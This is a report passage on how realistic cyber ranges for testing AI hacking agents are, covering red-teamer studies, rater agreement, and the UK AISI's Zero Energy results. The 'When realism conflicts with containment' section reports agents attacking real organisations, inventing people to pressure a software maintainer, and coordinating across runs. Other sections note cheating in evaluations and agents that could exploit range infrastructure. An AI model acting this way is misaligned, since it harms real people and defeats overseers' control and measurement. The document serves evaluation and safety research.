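### Professional attackers in simulated networks

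The Tularosa study put 132 professional red teamers into a simulated network of 50 machines and 130 user accounts for two days. Staff had used the network beforehand so that the logs would contain activity. For some participants, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines would but could not be broken into. They also warned some participants, both with and without decoys, that the network might contain deception.

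At the end of each day, participants rated their confusion, self-doubt, confidence, surprise and frustration. The published results include no rating of the network's realism. The closest is a question about the tools provided, which scored 3.51 out of 5. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues treated it as a stand-in for one aspect of realism, but an operator can be content with the tools in a network that looks nothing like a company's. The researchers conceded that the network had no real users and no "unexplained messiness". The participants also worked alone, with one day per network, whereas most normally worked in groups of two or three for a week or two.

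The results still provide some evidence of how well professionals recognise a fake. On a scale from 1 (definitely no deception) to 5 (definitely deception), participants averaged 3.60 on the first day when the network contained decoys and 2.19 when it didn't. They partly noticed the difference, but they were often unsure, and some suspected decoys that weren't there. In the pilots, attackers frequently mistook real machines for decoys, according to *The Next Wave*, a US National Security Agency review reposted by the deception vendor Acalvio.

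A later analysis, *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021), counted the failure messages that participants saw from one well-known attack. The group that had decoys but no warning saw 3,015, while each of the other groups saw about 1,100. The researchers think this is probably because people who don't suspect deception keep retrying and blame themselves or their tools. An operator attacking a range might do the same. If a simulated machine fails in a way no real one would, the operator may blame a typing error and never report the failure.

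Warning reviewers to look for artificial features also has a drawback. In the groups with decoys, participants who had been warned touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, versus 21 minutes for the others, apparently because they were searching for the deception. One wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". An evaluator should probably let operators attack the range first and ask only afterwards what seemed artificial. Mixing in unlabelled extracts from a real network would show how often reviewers call real things fake.

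IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, supports similar experiments through its ReSCIND programme on the psychology of attackers. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 61 skilled attackers tried to steal data from a simulated small business. Its network had 38 machines and only one complete attack route. For 41 of the attackers, the researchers added bait, such as accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator rights. These attackers aimed a smaller share of their commands at machines on the complete route than the control group did.

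The attackers filled in a survey every hour. The companion paper on the data, by Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, lists questions about tactics, reasoning and mood, but none about the realism of the network. It describes the range as having "high ecological validity", meaning that behaviour there should resemble behaviour in real settings, but this is the designers' own assessment. One more question in the hourly survey would have recorded the attackers' views on realism with almost no extra effort. The experiment does show that planted objects can divert skilled people, so if an operator doesn't complain, that is weak evidence that a range is realistic.

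### The workshop of 25 experts

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, published in April 2026, grew out of an online workshop held in November 2025. The workshop's 25 participants came from universities, companies and governments. They specialised in training defensive programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good results, so they were not red-team operators as such. Many of the environments in their field are abstract simulators without full machines.

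The workshop had three sessions: one on the limitations of current environments, one on modelling, design and testing, and the last on best practice and the most pressing open problems. In each session, participants wrote down their answers independently on a shared online whiteboard before discussing them, which makes it harder for the first speaker to set the agenda. Nobody could attribute a remark to a participant afterwards, which encourages people to be frank about their employers' products.

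The anonymity also makes the findings harder to weigh. The organisers sorted the notes by theme and did not publish how many experts raised each fault, so a complaint may have come from two people or twenty. Participants could also add material to the paper later, so the published advice goes beyond the workshop's conclusions.

Participants repeatedly complained about "magic" observations, meaning information that no real defender would have, such as a reliable list of the compromised machines. The paper also criticises simulated attackers that follow one fixed strategy and simulated users who behave too simply to get in a defender's way. In many simulators, the attacker, the defender and the users take turns, and every action takes the same amount of time. On a real network, everyone acts at once, and restoring a server may take an hour while the attack continues.

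Ranges with full machines avoid some of these faults, because their programs run at the same time and scans take a realistic amount of time. But the instructions can still give agents magic information. The AI defenders that started with a network plan and every administrator password knew more than most SOCs do.

The paper advises builders to begin by writing down what the network is for, what needs protecting, what the attacker wants and what the defenders can do. They should then make a small version that keeps the essential decisions, and add realism in stages. Attackers should vary their strategy, and builders should base the users' behaviour on real logs where possible. These priorities rest on experience, and the paper doesn't test whether agents trained in environments that follow the advice perform better on real networks.

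### Measuring believability

Tung and colleagues used a questionnaire about realism to study whether AI-generated attack paths could replace expert-written ones in defence exercises. Organisers routinely hand out questionnaires after exercises but seldom check that the questions measure what they should. The team knew of only one published questionnaire for such exercises, made for an attack-imitation tool called Lore, and it had a single question on realism. With one question, nobody can check whether a respondent's answers are consistent or whether everyone means the same thing by "realistic".

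The team's own questionnaire has 12 statements on learning, engagement, believability and challenge, each rated from 1 to 7. The three on believability cover whether the adversary's strategy felt real, whether its actions built logically on each other, and whether the attack was a credible threat to the organisation. After a large exercise in Singapore in 2025, 75 defenders each rated three attacks, two written by people and one generated, without knowing which was generated.

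| | Generated attacks | Attacks written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Average believability, out of 7 | 5.66 | 5.69 |
| Machines compromised | 3 and 4 | 11 and 28 |
| Techniques that didn't need a published software flaw | 4 and 5 | 14 and 10 |
| Ways of keeping access to the network | none | 2 to 4 |

The believability scores are nearly identical, and the team's statistical test ruled out a difference of half a standard deviation or more, but the attacks were very different. Those differences may not affect believability, or the defenders may have been unable to see them because they saw only the traces the attacks left. The questionnaire may also not be sensitive enough to detect them.

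Some evidence supports the last explanation. Scores were bunched towards the top of the scale, which left little room for one attack to score higher than another. Believability and challenge had a correlation of 0.90, so respondents may largely have been rating how good they thought each attack was overall. Differences between respondents accounted for 76 to 83% of the variation in scores, so someone who gave one attack high marks tended to give high marks to all three. A range that scores 5.7 with one group of reviewers is therefore not necessarily more realistic than one that scores 5.2 with another. To make the scores comparable, the same people would have to rate both ranges, or a range and a real network.

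Only 75 of the 129 defenders who faced the generated attacks gave usable answers, and those who enjoyed the exercise may have been more willing to reply. The defenders also judged the attack, not the network. Tung and colleagues measured whether people could treat the exercise as real, because doing so helps people learn, and they don't expect an exercise attack to be indistinguishable from a real one. A range for testing agents needs a stricter standard, because a file server with empty folders might not spoil a defender's training but would shorten an agent's search.

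### Agreement and chance

Two operators who review the same range and call most of its features realistic will agree on many of them by chance, so their agreement doesn't by itself show that they are right. Suppose each operator judges the same 20 features and calls 15 realistic, and they agree on 14. If their judgments were unrelated, they would still agree on 12.5 features on average.

| | Second operator: realistic | Second operator: unrealistic |
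|---|---|---|
| First operator: realistic | 12 | 3 |
| First operator: unrealistic | 3 | 2 |

Agreement of 70% sounds respectable. But if both had handed out their 15 favourable verdicts at random, they would both have said "realistic" for 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of features and both "unrealistic" for 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. That makes 62.5%, or 12.5 features out of 20. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers have filled:

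κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.2

In the Tularosa study, two raters scored participants' written answers about deception. They agreed 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply that the raters would have agreed about a quarter of the time by chance alone. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues called this level of agreement satisfactory in 2019, but the threshold in the 2021 analysis was 0.80.

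One problem with kappa is that it depends on how many faults there are to find. If the two operators had each called 10 features realistic and again agreed on 14, kappa would have been 0.4 instead of 0.2. It is also imprecise with only 20 features. The 95% range around 0.2 runs roughly from −0.3 to 0.7, which is too wide to conclude that these reviewers are unreliable. The table is more useful to a builder than kappa because it shows that eight features drew an objection from at least one operator, and that only two of those drew objections from both.

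Some reviewers disagree only because they have different kinds of company in mind, and stating the range's intended use beforehand prevents that. Any remaining disagreements may reflect how much real companies vary, and averaging the verdicts would then lose that information. It is better to ask reviewers to write down their reasons before they talk to each other.

Reviewers also differ in skill. In the ReSCIND experiments that Beltz and colleagues ran, 148 applicants took a test of hacking skills after passing an initial screening, and only 100 passed it. Experts are also prone to the usual errors of human judgment. Beltz and colleagues report that in another ReSCIND study, with 111 cyber experts, 81% of the biases examined from the psychological literature also appeared in cyber tasks. Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes, is a risk for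 a reviewer who decides in the first hour that a range is fake. Two reviewers trained at the same company may share blind spots, so even a high kappa between them would not prove that they are right.

### Clients who buy tests

Operators know the networks of organisations that pay for red-team tests, and these are not typical. For example, if 2% of 950 small companies and 40% of 50 large ones buy tests, the operators' clients are 19 small companies and 20 large ones. Large companies are 5% of all the companies but about half of the clients. The surveyors would probably not be among the clients.

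This is a serious objection to relying on operators to judge representativeness, but it matters much less for fidelity. Active Directory works the same way in a company that has never hired a tester, so an operator can tell whether a simulated domain controller responds as it should. To learn what small firms are like, an evaluator could also ask the contractors who run their computers, or the investigators called in after a break-in. Investigators have the opposite bias from operators, since they see only companies where something went wrong, but a fault that both recognise is unlikely to be peculiar to the companies either group sees.

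### Human attackers and AI agents

Operators judge difficulty by what is hard for human attackers. In the tests that Tung and colleagues ran with two AI tools, one tool dismissed an attack because the target's version number didn't match, though a skilled tester would have tried it anyway. The other lost its connection to a machine eight times over three runs, and each time it broke in again without first making the connection stable. Few operators would list keeping a connection open as a hard part of a range, because they do it out of habit.

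Agents also change faster than operators' opinions of them. Sperisen and colleagues found that AI in April 2026 made offensive skills far more widely available than 2025 models had. An operator who last watched an agent a year ago may be badly wrong about what current agents can do.

Researchers should ask operators what real networks contain, and run agents to learn what is hard for them. OCCULT, a framework from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, shows how experts can contribute without having to predict the results. SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* quotes the team's view that offensive operations are often "more of an art" than a science. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) want security experts to turn that art into repeatable tests, and their paper, *OCCULT*, offers three benchmarks as examples. One is a set of multiple-choice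 questions about offensive operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of them correctly. MITRE also has models act as attackers in its simulation, CyberLayer.

A model might correctly answer that a tester should stabilise a connection and still fail to do so in the middle of an attack, so the simulation is more informative than the questions. That makes the simulation's realism important. MITRE, which built CyberLayer, calls it "high-fidelity", but this is not an independent assessment.

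### Reviewers with something to sell

Companies that sell ranges have the same problem. SpecterOps describes its service as a "neutral, independently operated proving ground" with no bias towards any model or vendor, but neutrality between models doesn't make it a neutral judge of its own scenarios. It also sells expert assessments of how models behave in its ranges. A customer who buys both the range and the assessment has nobody independent to point out that a model succeeded because of a flaw in the range.

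Independent operators may also have a stake in the verdict. A competitor gains by finding faults, and someone who breaks into networks for a living may prefer to believe that an AI agent could do it only in a simplified network.

Excluding everyone with a stake in the result would leave few people who know the subject. It would also exclude the builders, who know best which shortcuts they took. It makes sense to ask the builder for a list of those shortcuts and to get the verdict from an outsider whose fee doesn't depend on the result. Evaluators should also press reviewers for specifics, because others can check a specific claim regardless of the reviewer's motives. If a competitor complains that all the accounts date from the same afternoon, anyone can look up the dates. The competitor's motives matter much more if the only finding is that the range "doesn't feel real".

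## How practitioner review changes a range

If a reviewer points out that all nineteen accounts in the surveyors' range were created on the same afternoon, the builder can spread the dates over ten years. But the retired partner's account may then be newer than the drawings he signed, so someone has to check the range again. Agents also find faults that no reviewer thought of. Evaluators therefore learn more from operators by consulting them several times, between rounds of building and testing, than by asking for one verdict at the end.

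### The review cycle

The cycle starts with a threat model, which describes who attacks the network, what they want, where they start and who might stop them. For the surveyors, it might describe a criminal who got into the bookkeeper's PC by email and wants to lock the firm's drawings for ransom, while nobody is monitoring the network. According to Ghanem, AISI moved to custom ranges to meet the needs of its risk modelling.

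Experts then review the design before anyone builds it. An operator might ask why a surveying firm has no scanner, or why its technician never reused a password. Changing the plan takes minutes, but once the machines exist, adding a scanner also means adding its account, saved files and invoice. A defender would probably recommend closing the open folder on the bookkeeper's PC, which would make the network safer but less typical of small firms. The evaluator should therefore say whether the review is meant to improve security or realism.

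When the range is running, operators attack it. Their attempts reveal broken parts and show how long a human takes, for comparison with the agents' times. If the range has a planted path, the operators can also confirm that the path works.

Trial runs with agents come next, because an agent will try thousands of things that a person wouldn't bother with, including some that involve the equipment around the range. Suppose the surveyors' range has a hidden service that restores the five computers between runs. An agent that reaches this service could control every machine without attacking the firm, and a grader that checks only for control of the machines would give it full marks. This is a practical worry, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It helps to try a weak model as well as a strong one. If the weak model finishes easily,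 the range may have a shortcut. If both always stop at the same step, that step may be broken.

Someone then has to read the logs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Most of these are probably repeats, because models reread much of their own record as they work, but even 1% of them would come to about 550,000 words, the length of five or six novels. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. Automated searches can miss things, though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems, but it overlooked a set of transcripts that was later found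 to contain a fourth.

The builders then repair the range and release a new version. An operator may report thirty faults, and the builders may find from the logs that only six affected what the agents did. They should first fix the faults that gave agents unearned credit, because those make the existing scores wrong. A repair can also break something that worked, so the builders have to repeat the earlier checks and publish a list of what they changed.

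### Building Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy went through much of this cycle. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Zero Energy, the hardest, took five months to design, build and secure. Zorz reports that SpecterOps helped build it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the design followed many standard defensive practices, including threat modelling and an expert security review.

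The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. It has separate Active Directory forests for its corporate, management and research systems, and automated endpoint protection. Both attackers and defenders contributed to the design, but the network looks more like a defender's idea of a well-run network than like the ones red-team operators usually describe. It has strong controls and none of the forgotten accounts and old servers that helped CISA's red team so much.

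The most important change from earlier AISI ranges was that Zero Energy had no planted path, which removed the telltale signs that planted weaknesses leave. But a planted path also proves to the builders that at least one solution exists. Without that proof, a range nobody finishes may be either very secure or impossible.

### The results

The agents settled the question quickly.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
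|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some press coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months spent building the test, but Thesis9 points out that this compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it. The table does not compare the models with human attackers.

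The success rates don't show which Astra model is the better attacker, because neither failed a completed run. They are also imprecise, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would solve twelve runs out of twelve about 5% of the time. The times and costs separate the models better, since the newer one was nearly three times as fast. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, and without a list of planted steps there was no partial score to show how close it came.

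According to AISI, both Astra models treated the range as a research problem. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger problem-solving. The new range partly explains the behavior, because agents have little reason to do original research when a planted weakness is available. But the range can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. Other evidence also points to a real difference between the models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

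AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). This kind of mistake is likely because ranges take time to build. A trial run with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, would have suggested that Zero Energy was too hard for current models. That would no longer have been true by November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Builders who set the difficulty by the best model available when they start will often finish with a range that is too easy.

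OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk framework, and AISI said that its own results supported the rating. One of the criteria is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal, so the strength of AISI's evidence depends partly on how hardened its target was.

### How the departures from reality affected the result

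AISI lists many ways in which Zero Energy differed from a real company. One is that AISI turned off the models' safeguards, which affects how the results apply to the public versions but not how realistic the network was. The other differences don't all affect the result in the same direction. The directions in the table are inferences from how intrusions work, since AISI has not measured the effect of each difference.

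| Departure | Probable effect on the agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No SOC or incident response | Much easier | Nobody could remove an agent during a run lasting many hours |
| Router error | Easier | Agents could reach internal machines without taking over the outer ones first |
| Credential Guard off | Easier, by an unknown amount | Logins in memory were less protected |
| Patches from before September 2026 | Slightly easier | A later patch might have closed a hole that the agents used |
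| No real users | Harder | There was nobody to deceive, and probably fewer logins to steal |
| No legacy systems | Probably harder | Old systems add clutter, but also many of the weaknesses intruders use |
| No cloud services | Unclear | Cloud services add ways in as well as protections |
| Small network | Unclear | There were fewer ways in, but less to search |
| No internet access | Harder | Agents could not download tools or look things up |

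The missing SOC probably had the largest effect, and it also hid a difference between the two Astra models. Both scored 100% without a SOC, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. If a SOC had a 5% chance each hour of noticing and removing an agent, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would have about a 45% chance of escaping removal, and one lasting 42.6 hours would have about an 11% chance. These figures only illustrate why speed matters, because real detection rates vary from hour to hour and an agent that knew somebody was watching might work differently.

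The effect of Credential Guard depends on how the agents reached the domain controller. It protects logins held in a machine's memory, but not the domain controller's database, which stores the password hash the agents were looking for. Turning it off would have helped an agent that stole an administrator's login on the way to the domain controller, but made no difference to one that found a flaw in the domain controller itself. An operator could tell whether it mattered by checking the logs for runs in which the agent used a login taken from memory.

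The patches were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. An operator would hardly call that unrealistic, since CISA's teams have found much older software in large organisations. The age of the patches matters more for the claim that the target was hardened. If a fix released in September or October would have stopped every run, the result applies only to companies that are slow to install updates. The agents had no internet access during the test, so they could not look up flaws announced after the patches were released.

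The router error let the agents skip the outer machines, so AISI treats the runs as assumed compromise. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models could do once they could reach the internal machines, but little evidence of whether they could have got past the outer ones. The agents were still worse off than the intruder at the surveyors' firm, because they had no account.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve them. This is a fair description of the models' skill, but 12 out of 12 is not a floor for their success against a company with a working SOC, since the missing SOC and the router error both made success more likely. These two faults matter much less for a company whose network nobody monitors and where an intruder already has a foothold. The lack of users and old systems may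 well have made Zero Energy harder to attack than a real network of that kind.

### Two starting points

According to Thesis9, AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. This will separate breaking in from moving around inside. If AISI had only fixed the router, a future failure would be hard to interpret, because an agent stuck at the outer machines can't show what it could do inside.

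Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 12 runs that start outside the network and 11 of 12 that start inside. If breaking in gives it as good a position as the foothold that AISI provides, it breaks in about 27% of the time (0.25 divided by 0.92). A company would conclude that its outer defences stop most of the attacks, but that an employee who opens a malicious attachment could let an attacker past them. If the model succeeded in 11 of 12 runs from each starting point, the outer defences would be adding little protection.

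Operators should review the foothold, because starting from an employee's PC with an ordinary login would give very different results from starting on a server with administrator rights. Operators know which footholds intruders usually obtain. They could also say how quickly a SOC would find each one, which would help AISI add the live response that Zero Energy still lacks.

### Comparing scores between versions

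Every repair makes the range a slightly different test. Suppose AISI fixes the router, turns on Credential Guard and adds a defender, and a new model then solves 9 of 12 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 12 of 12 on the old version, but the new model isn't necessarily worse, because the changes may have made the range harder. The only way to tell is to run GPT-6.2 Astra on the new version too.

| | Old version | New version |
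|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 (imagined) |
| A newer model | not tested | 9 of 12 (imagined) |

With these figures, the newer model looks better, and the repairs account for the fall in scores. The evidence is still thin, because two equally good models would differ by at least three successes, in either direction, about 29% of the time by chance. More runs would help, as would comparing times and costs.

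Repeating an old test with twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 at the median price, far less than five months of work by a team of specialists. AISI could also measure how much each of three repairs matters by testing eight versions of the range, one for each combination of repairs made or left out. Twelve runs on each version would cost about $16,000 in tokens, plus the cost of the defender. Access may be a bigger obstacle than money. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards turned off, so it would need OpenAI's cooperation to use the same model again, and developers eventually withdraw old models.

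Evaluators can also keep the old version unchanged and run new models on both versions. This preserves a continuous record, but it soon becomes uninformative if every new model solves the old version, as has nearly happened with The Last Ones. AISI says that Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much. Evaluators could better compare the two ranges' difficulty if a few models solved some runs on each. They can't estimate the difference if one model solves everything on the old range and another solves nothing on the new one.

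If agents got credit for an old score through a shortcut, the evaluator should withdraw or relabel it. AISI in effect relabeled the Zero Energy runs by calling them assumed compromise. Minor changes, such as more believable account dates, may not need a new comparison if the evaluator can confirm from the logs that no agent looked at the dates.

### When realism conflicts with containment

AISI was making this kind of comparison when it had its most serious accident. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test of seven models on an existing range and a new one, with 122 runs in total. The agents had access to the open internet because real attackers use it all the time and AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools.

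AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

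The test's design contributed to this behavior in several ways. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within its limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave the open internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, and nobody was watching the runs live. AISI cautions that the mistake in the instructions is only part of the explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

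A red-team operator would probably have noticed the missing limits, since operators agree with every client on what they may not touch. Someone asked only to judge the range's realism would have been less likely to object to the internet access, which made the agents' situation more like a real attacker's.

The accident also made the measurements less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Averaging over many runs is sound only if each run starts afresh. This would have been a particular problem on Zero Energy, because AISI must have had several copies running at once. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, which is at most 96 hours, but twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours and a minimum of 5.3 would take at least 130 hours one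 after another.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to tighten control of internet access, add monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and review how it designs its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made these changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its testing. Internet access used to be standard in AISI's cyber tests but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Agents on Zero Energy had no internet access.

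Removing internet access makes a range less realistic, but how much this matters depends on whether the model succeeds. The Astra models succeeded without it, so a real attacker with the same models and an internet connection would presumably do at least as well. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret, because it might have succeeded with a tool or manual that it could not download. An evaluator could partly address this by storing common tools and manuals inside the range, and an operator could say which ones an attacker would need most.

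One of the promised changes fits poorly with a range like Zero Energy. AISI now checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route, but a range without a planted path has no intended route. The agents may therefore face an impossible task, and AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules. Removing the planted path therefore makes containment more important as well as making the range more realistic. AISI also had reason to be cautious because it found in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

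An alternative is to simulate the internet too, including the people on it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) did this to study the accident. In these copies of the original test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

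Agents in a range have good reason to believe that the company is fictional, but some assume that everyone they meet is fictional too. A more realistic range wouldn't necessarily correct this, because an agent that has seen one convincing fictional company might also mistake a real volunteer for a character. Evaluators therefore can't rely on agents to recognise where the range ends. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

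Cutting the internet connection works only if the builders have actually done it. In the four incidents that Anthropic described in September, Claude was working in cyber tests built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Like the router error in Zero Energy, this was a difference between the planned network and the one the builders made, and nobody would find it by judging whether the file server looked convincing.

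*Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, warns against relying only on instructions or a model's own safeguards. It recommends regular tests of the emergency shutdown and a threat model for the test environment itself, covering how an agent might misuse its tools, permissions and network access. Operators could help with this too. An evaluator who has already hired one to attack the surveyors' five computers could pay for another day and ask the operator to try to reach the real internet from the bookkeeper's PC.

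## What a result on a range says about real networks

AISI built Zero Energy to find out whether a model could discover and exploit an attack path in a well-designed network where nobody had planted one, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs answer that question. Most companies have a different question, which is whether the model could break into a network like theirs. To get from one to the other, a reader needs an argument with three premises:

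1. The agent succeeded on the range.
2. The range has the features that decide whether such an attack works.
3. Real networks of a given kind have the same features.

If all three hold, the agent would probably succeed on real networks of that kind.

### The argument from success

The first premise depends on what counted as success and which model was attacking. On Zero Energy, the goal was one administrator's password hash. An intruder who has it can do almost anything in that part of the network, but a criminal who wants a ransom still has to find valuable data and lock it before anyone intervenes. Thesis9 notes that the test did not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security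 users. The result therefore applies to attackers who can get round those restrictions.

The second premise is harder to check. Evaluators can see from logs which weaknesses an agent used, but not how something the range lacked, such as a SOC, would have affected the result. The best check is to change one feature and run the agent again, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did when they added defenders. Operators can suggest which features to change, because they remember what stopped them during client engagements.

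The third premise concerns a whole population of networks, so it is seldom simply true or false. Suppose an agent takes over a range like the surveyors' network in 90% of attempts. If 60% of small firms share the decisive features, such as a saved administrator login and nobody watching, and the agent succeeds at only 20% of the others, it would take over 62% of small firms (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). If only 10% of firms shared those features, the figure would fall to 27%. An evaluator has usually measured only the 90%.

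### The argument from failure

When an agent fails on a range, a company might also hope to conclude that it is safe from real attackers. That conclusion assumes that the agent was stopped by something also found in real networks, and that real attackers will have nothing the agent lacked.

A few failed runs are weak evidence that an agent never succeeds. An agent that can break into 5% of networks of a certain kind has about a 54% chance of failing all twelve runs in a test on such networks. A criminal who used it against 100 companies with networks of that kind would expect to get into five of them.

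Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to a network's defences. They run out of tokens, get stuck on a broken step, or face a range that has no solution. Some models refuse the task. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a model that declined a task because it had no credentials, while a version tuned for security work carried out the same task.

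The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that attackers will have nothing more than the tested agent. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two AISI ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing power spent on an attempt improved performance by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. A model that fails with 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with a billion. At the per-token price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, a billion tokens would cost about $2,300, which many criminals could afford.

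It is also easy to read too much into a failure on Booz Allen's index of models' hacking skill. Booz Allen is a consultancy that argues for putting more effort into defence, so it has an interest in the subject, but it scores models sensibly, using network traffic and machine logs instead of the models' own claims. According to The Next Web, every model scored near the maximum on the easy test, which involves finding planted flaws in a small piece of code, but all nine frontier models scored zero on the difficult test, which involves finding genuine, unknown flaws in a large software library.

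The contrast is a good reason to distrust results from planted flaws, but it offers little reassurance, because Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra has found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The index's ranking of models was also fragile, since adding a cheap piece of software erased it.

### A live university network

One way to test these arguments is to run agents on a real network. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, using the computer science networks of a large American research university, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Most ran Unix-type systems, and only a few ran Windows. Ten professionals each received $2,000, an ordinary student's account and a Kali machine, and the team asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. The AI agents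 worked from the same kind of machine.

The team had built its own scaffold, ARTEMIS. A supervising model assigns tasks to other models that work in parallel, and a separate module checks their findings. Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and severity.

| Attacker | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 9 | 95.2 |
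| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent (an older scaffold) with GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |
| Incalmo with GPT-5 | 0 | 0 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The exact ranking means little, because each agent made only one attempt and only ten people took part. One professional had also studied the network from outside before the test began. But some of the differences are large, and simpler tests would not have predicted them. On Cybench, a set of CTF puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent. On the university's network, its score in ARTEMIS was nearly three times its score in CyAgent.

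Incalmo's zero findings at the university bear directly on the argument from success. With Claude Sonnet 4, the system had captured something important in 37 of the 40 MHBench networks, which its own designers built. On the university's network, which was not built for it, it stalled early in reconnaissance and found nothing. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid way of ordering tasks. The university test also used a different model, so the comparison is imperfect.

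The agents' mistakes also depended on details that a range builder might leave out. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page in a web browser. ARTEMIS, which worked only with text commands, reported minor faults in the page and moved on. The professionals gave up on an old server whose encryption modern browsers rejected, but ARTEMIS told its command-line tool to ignore the problem and got in. It also reported some failed logins as successful because the server answered with a normal-looking page.

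When the team gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each at least once. It mostly had trouble noticing the right weakness. A human accomplice could supply such hints, which is another reason to be cautious when interpreting its failures.

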